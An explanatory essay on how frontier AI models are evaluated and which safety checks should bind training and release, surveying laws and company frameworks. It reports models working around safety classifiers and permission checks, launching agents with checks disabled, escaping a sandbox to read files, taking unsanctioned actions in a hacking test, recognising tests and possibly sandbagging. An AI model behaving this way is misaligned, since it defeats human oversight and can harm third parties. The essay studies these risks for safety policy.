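### Testing what the model tends to do

To assess propensities, Anthropic combined a large automated audit with records of employees' use of the model. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore an explicit limit or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe users who said they had permission for something when it had no way to check. It was also more willing than recent models to state a falsehood when instructed to, if it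 thought the lie would do little harm.

Forecasts based on loss or benchmark scores could not have predicted this mixture. Direct testing also shows how faults change between models. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a scientific reference, a known problem with earlier models, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found. This error is harder to catch because checking that the paper exists does not reveal it.

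While monitoring employees' use, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses and were aimed at finishing the user's task.

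A propensity can look very different under other conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of UK AISI's hacking test, with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. This result doesn't indicate how often the model would take such actions in ordinary use, but it shows that a model can take them very rarely in an office setting and still take them often when it has to attack something.

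Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of such incidents, which it discussed in its August risk report.

### Attacking the safeguards

To test the safeguards, evaluators look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to help with something its developer meant to block. Attackers inside and outside Anthropic tried to break the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, and the company reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is only partly reassuring because new techniques keep appearing. Bowen and colleagues say that tests with safeguards give a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause.

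Evaluators also have to count harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests but also blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it will block 99 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. A company under pressure from the affected customers may loosen the classifier and let more dangerous requests through.

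Anthropic did the opposite with Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at hacking, the company kept a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some legitimate work. The classifiers made fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

A tester also has to specify which protections were in place. Claude's consumer website gives the model written safety instructions, and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result describes the model alone, since a customer would also encounter the safeguards.

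### Bringing in outside testers

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. METR (2026) had access for ten business days to examine whether the model could automate AI research. METR ran only a few tests and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with an employee and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text.

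Ten days is long enough to run existing tests but probably not to design harder ones, which METR increasingly needs. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on mistakes it had seen the model make, such as misreading subtle instructions, and partly on information from Anthropic.

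In March 2026, METR had only a limited period to test an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, which take nearly ten months at the rate METR now estimates. A direct test can therefore be hardly more precise than a forecast when a model is close to the limit of what the test can measure.

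The model may also change after outside evaluators finish testing it. METR (2026) dated its observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to September 23. Anthropic released the model on November 9, nearly seven weeks later. A developer could reduce this problem by rerunning some of the evaluators' tests on the final version and publishing any differences in the results.

Outside testers still find problems a company has missed. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but it is useful evidence about both the model and the sandbox.

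### Deciding whether to release it

After these evaluations, the developer can release the model to everyone, offer a restricted version, limit access to certain customers, or keep it inside the company.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in Claude Mythos Preview's test scores and, citing the model's hacking ability, decided against general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The model was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, so a developer relying on the trend could have planned a normal release in April, and only tests of the model itself could show that this would be a mistake.

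The restriction was meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers got the same tool. It does not reduce the risk of theft, and it delays the benefits for everyone else. Small organisations may wait longest, although they have few security staff.

Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The two-version arrangement began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Mythos 5 generally did better on METR's software tasks than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so the underlying model was not weaker. The public version had safeguards that passed some requests to a less capable model. A release decision therefore depends as much on safeguard tests as on capability tests, and a developer that can improve its safeguards does not have to withhold a dangerous model forever.

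The arrangement continued in November, when Anthropic invited organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company now has to vet applicants well enough to keep out criminals, and its classifiers have to withstand attempts at misuse by everyone else.

Anthropic applied stricter biological safeguards to Mythos 5 and 5.1 than to its weaker models, even though it had concluded that neither had reached the CB-2 threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful result, because a developer can tighten safeguards gradually as the evidence gets more worrying, even when the threshold itself requires a yes-or-no answer.

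### When the model recognises the test

All these results depend on the assumption that the model behaves in a test as it would in real use, but models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic has measured this by examining models' internal activity as well as what they write. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice.

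| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its main criticism is that Anthropic has said little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. A model that noticed every test and behaved the same anyway would be no problem for evaluators, and Anthropic asks for this consistency in Claude's constitution, the document describing how it wants Claude to act.

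Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, and that the model always behaves well in the 43% where it acts on its suspicion. All the misconduct is then in the other 57%, where the rate is about 1.75%. If real use resembled that 57%, the audit would have understated the misconduct rate by less than half. But the scenarios that tempt a model most strongly are often the most contrived and therefore the easiest to recognise. The remaining 57% might be mostly mild situations, in which case the audit could understate the rate by much more.

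Recognizing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. An evaluator cannot be sure that either misconduct or good conduct seen in a test would also occur in real use.

Evaluators could learn more by running the same task in a crude setting and a realistic one, or by suppressing the internal signs that the model recognises a test and seeing whether its choices change. They can also study transcripts of real work, where there is no test to recognise. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes as one limitation of its argument.

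### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could fail it on purpose, a behaviour called sandbagging. This would be especially dangerous because a low score on such a test is normally reassuring.

Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which would make the monitoring result less reassuring.

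The helpful-only version's partial refusals are a milder form of the same problem. The evaluator records a score below the model's real ability whether the model refuses because training left it reluctant or because it is trying to seem harmless. Evaluators can easily spot an open refusal, but they may take a subtly bad answer to a biology question for an honest mistake.

Evaluators can check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by looking for inconsistent results. If a model does very well on harmless protein design but poorly on a dangerous task that needs the same skills, they should find out why, perhaps by fine-tuning a copy on correct solutions to similar problems and testing it again. A sharp rise in the score after a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability. Sandbagging is much less of a concern when a model has done well, as Mythos 5.1 did when it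 scored 0.87 on a virology task.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test will not reveal failures that are too rare to appear in it, even if the model is honest and has every tool it needs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for 1 prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including one of these prompts, but ten billion real prompts would include about 100.

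In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such failures. They give every test prompt a risk score, which measures how close the model came to failing. For example, if p is the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to a prompt, the score might be −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. For a specific reply, evaluators can calculate p even if the model never gives it, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible text.

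Let S(τ) be the share of prompts with a score above τ. Jones and colleagues found that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often falls on a nearly straight line:

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

If there are M test prompts, the ith highest score gets an estimated share of i/(M + 1). The forecaster fits the line to the top few scores to find a and b, then extends it. Among n real prompts, the highest score should be near the level that 1 prompt in n exceeds, which is

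Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

In an invented example with 9,999 test prompts, the highest score represents 1 prompt in 10,000, the tenth highest 1 in 1,000, and the hundredth highest 1 in 100. With base-10 logarithms, the line through these points has a = −2.5 and b = −8.5.

| How rare the prompt is | Risk score | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.2 | 0.01% |
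| 1 in 10,000 (measured) | −1.8 | 0.24% |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100 million (forecast) | −0.2 | 29% |

An evaluator who collected one reply to each test prompt would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful. But the forecast is that the worst of 100 million prompts would produce a harmful reply almost a third of the time.

The forecast can be wrong if the line bends beyond the last measured point, or if real users send a kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

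They propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small group, which stands in for the test, and a large one, which stands in for real use. They fit the line to the small group's highest scores, measure its error in predicting the large group's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce that error. Training could make the model predictable by making it uniformly dangerous, so they allow only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

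In one example, the forecast for a small model was too low by a factor of about 63 before training and within a factor of 2 afterward. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this example because the original error was large. Its squared error fell by a factor of 5.2, compared with a median of 3.3 across all 40 sets of prompts in that experiment. In an artificial game in which a model had to keep a password secret, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, while training the model simply to be safer reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

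This is promising, but far from a test that could support the release of a frontier model. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. In the toxic-prompt example, they extrapolated about eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, whereas going from a million test prompts to ten billion real ones would mean extrapolating 10,000-fold. Attackers, who keep changing a prompt until it works, may also reach the worst cases much sooner than the extrapolation implies. And because the method changes the model, a developer would have to use it before running the other tests, or run them again.

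## Which checks should be able to stop the next step

A check is binding if failing it stops the next step until someone resolves the problem. In 2026 OpenAI halted training runs and Anthropic delayed one, but each company acted on its own judgement and could have gone ahead. A law could remove that choice. Existing laws do so only to a limited extent, and there is little agreement on which step a stronger law should apply to.

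### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10^25 operations in training. It may know this before training starts, but it doesn't have to wait for permission. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks to the public and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

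Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code comes closest to a binding check at every stage, because signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. They must sort these risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, but they define the tiers themselves and decide which risks are acceptable.

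California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. No official can veto either step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so one fine is a small deterrent. Because vague commitments are harder to violate, the law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

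New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the clearest binding check on release in any of these laws. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, so it now relies mainly on disclosure.

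The table compares these rules with three company frameworks. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it uses the versions that METR reviewed in December 2025.

| Rule | Before or during training | Before internal use | Before release | Who can stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Notify the Commission | Continuing duty to assess and reduce risk | Evaluate the model and reduce serious risks | The Commission can seek restriction or recall, backed by fines |
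| EU Code of Practice (July 2025, voluntary) | Light tests at chosen points; continue only if risk is acceptable | Use only if risk is acceptable | Release only if risk is acceptable; report to the EU's AI Office | The company, under its own criteria |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework | Review risks before extensive use | Publish a report on the model | The company; the state can fine it |
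| New York's RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | The company; the state can fine it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (revised February and July 2026) | No published standard for starting a run | Regular risk reports | Safeguards matched to capability thresholds | Anthropic, which withdrew its promise to pause |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Version 2, April 2025) | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | The same safeguards at the Critical level | Safeguards at the High level | OpenAI |
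| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (Version 3.0, September 2025) | Security matched to capability levels | Safety case before large-scale use, at some levels of AI research ability | Safety case once a model reaches a critical level | Google |

Of the twelve company policies that METR reviewed, six had conditions for halting both development and release. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting release, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. A company that would halt only release could keep training a dangerous model and using it internally without breaking its policy.

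Even a written condition may leave the company free to decide whether to proceed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could lower theirs and still comply with their own frameworks. The scores are low partly because the field is new, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

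In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders tried to hold OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to their pledges by writing to their heads and asking all three companies to pause. His letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI had just treated Astra as possibly Critical, tightened its controls and continued to prepare the model for release. This was compatible with its promise, because OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were strong enough.

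### Approval before a large training run

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for approval before training. Governments would first require notice of planned frontier runs. Later, developers would have to submit a safety case covering the model's expected abilities and risks, the security of the run and the plans for testing. Eventually, each run would need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biology experiments already do, and could not go ahead unless the developer showed that the risks were low enough.

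To launch a rocket in the United States, the operator has to show that the expected number of public casualties is no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch, which it can do partly by choosing a flight path over the ocean. The regulator does not have to predict whether the rocket will explode. This is like judging an AI developer's containment instead of its model. But nobody can yet calculate the chance that a new model will break out of its sandbox, the way engineers can calculate where a rocket's debris would fall.

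Security is the part of such an approval for which a regulator could most easily set a standard now. Belfield points to a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company met level 3, which should stop criminal groups and dishonest insiders. A regulator that had required level 3 would have stopped every frontier run until the companies improved. That would have been expensive, but the companies would have known exactly what they had to do to resume.

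Belfield would enforce approval by letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. Auditors could look for secret runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, so the method would protect commercial secrets.

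He would also have regulators decide whether to authorise release, based on independent tests of the finished model. The forecast would not have to settle everything, because a developer approved to train could still be refused release.

### Checks before release and internal use

A government that checks models mainly before release can rely on measurements and does not have to block research because of a prediction. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, takes roughly this approach. It would let the government stop or discourage companies from deploying a model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. It also warns against overly broad regulatory powers.

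Five months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed that any US law on frontier AI should have five elements, three of which concern assessment. Companies would have to assess risks, including those from poor alignment, monitoring and security, whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would check that the company's precautions worked as described.

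The government could then block a release, a training run or an internal deployment if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland quotes Amodei's condition that these decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", which is meant to keep them from being arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, but he supports giving the government this power because he thinks it's better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

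Giving a regulator this power would be a significant change from existing US law. A company that could not show that its sandbox was sealed would have to repair the sandbox before training, whereas under SB 53 the same company might only have to describe its approach to containment.

The fourth element would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend this wait considerably. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies the same idea for a shorter time. The fifth element would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

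### How much the waiting period would achieve

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. They point out that Amodei had earlier hoped pacing might provide "an extra year or two", which the wait alone would not do. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one.

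Like the 14-day wait, this one would give evaluators time to study the model. It would be a binding check only if finding a serious fault had consequences. A wait that ends on day 60 regardless of the results gives evaluators no authority. The agency's power to extend the wait could provide that authority if the law named the findings that would justify an extension.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a stricter version from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who would start counting the time only when the company releases the model to the public. He accepts that release is risky because people may misuse the model, but thinks using it to build its successor is riskier. In his view, a company that doesn't trust its model enough to release it should not use it to build the next one.

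Patel's rule would make it harder for a company to gain a large lead by keeping its best models secret, and outsiders would find many faults during the waiting period. But he assumes that internal use is riskier than public release, which is not always true. A well-behaved model that is very good at designing pathogens could be relatively safe when only the company's engineers can use it and extremely dangerous when anyone can. If the company could use the model for research only after releasing it, the rule would add a reason to release it. A regulator could avoid this by starting the waiting period when independent evaluators get full access, though they would use the model in far fewer ways than the public would.

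Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He still objects mainly to the "operational excellence" theory behind the proposals, which he says Amodei asserts more than argues. He also thinks Anthropic's strategy of setting an example as a leading AI company encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as copy its precautions.

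This criticism is more about the standard a model must meet than the timing of the checks. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a risk assessment before training is useful only if the answer can remain "no" for a long time. Mowshowitz had written in August that he was most interested in requiring safety cases, out of several ways to slow AI development, though he acknowledged that they would be harder to implement. Such a rule would at least place the burden of proof on the developer. Under Amodei's wording, the government may have to show that a model is unacceptably risky before blocking it.

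### OpenAI's shared thresholds

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". At each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. Because these checks depend on the model's ability rather than on a date or a stage of development, one could stop a run in the middle of pre-training.

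Someone has to decide when a model has reached a threshold. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, even though they help competitors see how far ahead the company is.

Perplexity has an advantage for this purpose because it comes directly from the loss, which developers can forecast much better than any particular ability. A developer could use its trial runs to estimate whether the full-size model would cross the agreed threshold, prepare its safeguards beforehand, and then measure each checkpoint's perplexity to see when the model crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR employee who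 is not sure it is the right measure but considers it much better than computation alone, because much of the recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

Developers would need to measure prediction error in the same way. Suppose two models predict a page of text equally well, with a total error of 2,400, but one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their losses per token are 2.4 and 2.0, which give perplexities of 11.0 and 7.4. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Developers would also have to keep the test text secret, since a model that had seen it in training would predict it unusually well.

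A bigger problem is that perplexity describes the base model, and post-training can add a great deal of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it does. A cap would also give companies a reason to put more effort into post-training, which could make the remaining progress faster than in his data.

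This is a strong objection to using perplexity as a cap, but a weaker one to using it as a trigger. A developer can treat a low perplexity as a sign that a model needs close examination, and use tests after each stage of post-training to catch what perplexity misses. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

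The first safeguard that OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate is monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. To pass, a developer might have to show that monitors catch a given share of planted misconduct, including when the model has an incentive to hide it. But the developer can test this only on a model or checkpoint that already exists. Monitors that work well at the threshold may still fail on the more capable model that the next stage produces, so the developer would need to repeat the test during training.

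Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is hard to refute until OpenAI names a threshold and a standard of proof. The limits are supposed to rise as confidence in safety improves, and a company that wants to continue can usually claim to be more confident than it was last year. A fixed threshold and an outside judge would make the proposal much closer to a binding check.

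### What two imperfect checks can do

The choice between early and late checks depends partly on how often each is wrong. Suppose developers plan 1,000 models, of which 100 would be dangerous. A forecast before training flags 70% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. Developers train all the models anyway, and a test after training fails 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones.

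| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the forecast | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 4% |
| Flagged, then passed the test | 7 | 171 | 3.9% |
| Not flagged, then passed the test | 3 | 684 | 0.4% |

The forecast is informative, since a flagged model is seven times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one. But 180 of the 250 flagged models are harmless. If a regulator cancelled all 250, 3 dangerous models would pass the later test instead of 10, and the 180 harmless models would be cancelled too.

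Requiring flagged models to pass a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would achieve a similar result while wrongly rejecting about 9 harmless models instead of 180. Fewer than 1 of the 70 dangerous models would be likely to get through. The risk among flagged models that passed both tests would fall to about 0.4%, the same as for unflagged models that passed one.

All this assumes that the forecast and the test make independent mistakes. But both may miss the same models, for example if they are based on the same list of known dangers and a model has a danger that isn't on it. Suppose the test still misses 10 of the 100 dangerous models, but 8 of those 10 are among the 30 that the forecast missed. The risk after passing is then about 1.2% in both groups, so the forecast adds no information about a model that is known to have passed the test.

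If all 10 missed models are among the unflagged ones, 1.4% of the passing models that the forecast had cleared are dangerous, which now makes them riskier than the passing models it had flagged. Cancelling every flagged model would stop 180 harmless ones without preventing any dangerous model from passing, because the test would have caught the dangerous flagged models anyway. Evaluators can reduce the overlap between the forecast and the later test by having a different team design the test and by looking for dangers that the forecast did not consider.

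The calculation changes in favour of the early check if a model can do harm before anyone tests it. Let h be the chance that a dangerous model does harm during training or testing, or through the theft of a checkpoint. Suppose also that every dangerous model that passes the test does harm later. The total chance that a dangerous model does harm, once developers train it, is then

1 − 0.9(1 − h)

The next table returns to independent errors and compares training every model with cancelling those that the forecast flags.

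| Value of h | Models that do harm if all are trained | Models that do harm if flagged ones are cancelled | Harmless models cancelled for each harmful one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 3 | 26 |
| 20% | 28 | 8.4 | 9 |
| 50% | 55 | 16.5 | 5 |

With h at 20%, even a perfect test after training would come too late to stop 20 harmful models from doing damage. This makes an early veto easier to justify. The veto is now useful even with shared blind spots, because it still prevents early harm from the 70 flagged models.

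Stricter containment is again a possible alternative to cancellation. If it cuts h from 20% to 2% for flagged models, which must also pass the second test, the expected number of harmful models is about 10.5. The veto reduces that number from 28 to 8.4, so containment achieves nearly 90% of the veto's reduction without cancelling any model before training. But a tenfold improvement in containment is a generous assumption, and if containment does nothing against the most capable models, the regulator must still choose between cancelling them and accepting the risk.

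Nobody knows any of these rates, and learning them from experience will take a long time because only a few companies train frontier models. If five companies each trained two a year, it would take a decade to collect results from 100 models, and by then the oldest results would no longer be relevant.

### Objections to binding checks before training

Opponents of early checks can point to the false alarms in this example, which would be an even larger share of the flagged models if dangerous models were rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same forecast would flag 7 of them and 198 harmless ones. A regulator may also be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed but may never hear about a medicine that a cancelled model would have helped to discover.

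This is a good argument against treating every flag as a ban, but a much weaker one against requiring better security or additional tests before a flagged run can start. A developer that meets those conditions loses some time and money but can still train its model. Deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would also limit the damage an overcautious regulator could do.

One objection to binding checks is that a company or country that accepts them will fall behind one that does not. For companies in the same country, a law that applies to all of them largely answers this. Amodei, quoted by Stanton, argues that voluntary restraint is not enough because "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk. Without a law, companies could coordinate, but they may worry about breaking competition rules. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggests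 an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, a US law that can protect approved cooperation between competitors from antitrust cases. The agreement could set common standards and enforce coordinated delays.

Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with. Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of model weights. Belfield would go further and make imports of advanced chips conditional on a country having a certified system of regulation, monitored by an international agency. Lifland doubts that the US lead over China is nearly long enough for domestic measures to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

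The competitive argument also weakens as the danger grows. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher also quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the situation is now so dangerous that it is irrational for anyone at a leading company to work on capabilities, whatever the others do. He argues that if one company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree in August but had become much less sure. Whether Irving is right depends on how likely a rival is to follow. The pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about this, since both companies intended to resume within weeks.

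Critics also object that the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. Most proposals apply their early checks above some level of computation, often 10^26 operations. A developer with better algorithms could build a dangerous model below that level, and a harmless model could exceed it. Belfield admits that computation is only a proxy and that regulating by ability would be more direct. But a developer knows the planned computation before training and often learns the model's abilities only afterward. He acknowledges that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his proposal. Since he wrote, much of the progress has come from post-training and more efficient methods.

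A computation threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must submit an assessment, but a bad way to decide who passes. It exempts most developers, because few can afford runs of this size. A regulator could add other triggers to catch efficient models, such as low perplexity or a predecessor that came close to a dangerous level. Large reinforcement learning runs also need to count toward the threshold, and SB 53 includes them by adding the computation used in later training to that of the original run.

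### Objections to binding checks after training

By the time a developer runs a check after training, it has already spent most of the money. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and is expected to bring in $2 billion. Stopping before training costs the developer $1.5 billion in expected profit, while stopping afterward costs it the full $2 billion, because it can't recover what it spent on training. The developer's financial incentive to find a reason to pass the model is therefore $500 million larger after training.

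Defenders of late checks can reply that a model that fails one is rarely worthless. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but still gave it to selected organisations, and a developer can often return to an earlier checkpoint or add safeguards. These options make it easier to give an honest "no". They help less if the fault lies in the base model, since the developer may have to repeat months of pre-training.

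The pressure also affects how a company interprets its results. If a company has not set pass marks in advance, it can look at the scores and decide they are good enough. A company can also revise its policy, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. Mandatory testing by licensed outsiders would help if the developer could not choose a lenient tester or rush the work. Liability would add some pressure toward caution. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that complying with safety legislation should not protect a company from liability, so passing a weak test would not excuse carelessness. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so both men consider liability alone insufficient.

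The most serious objection is that the harm may already have happened, as it had at Hugging Face. Checks before internal use, which METR and Amodei both favour, partly answer this objection. They let evaluators test the model itself before staff give it real work and credentials, which is early enough to prevent harm from that use.

They would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. To stop it, someone would have needed the authority to delay the test until the sandbox was secure and the monitors were on, or to halt all such tests after the security alert on June 27. A binding check at this point would need little forecasting. The company could require any test with hacking tools to stop automatically when an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to restart only after someone outside the testing team confirms the repair.
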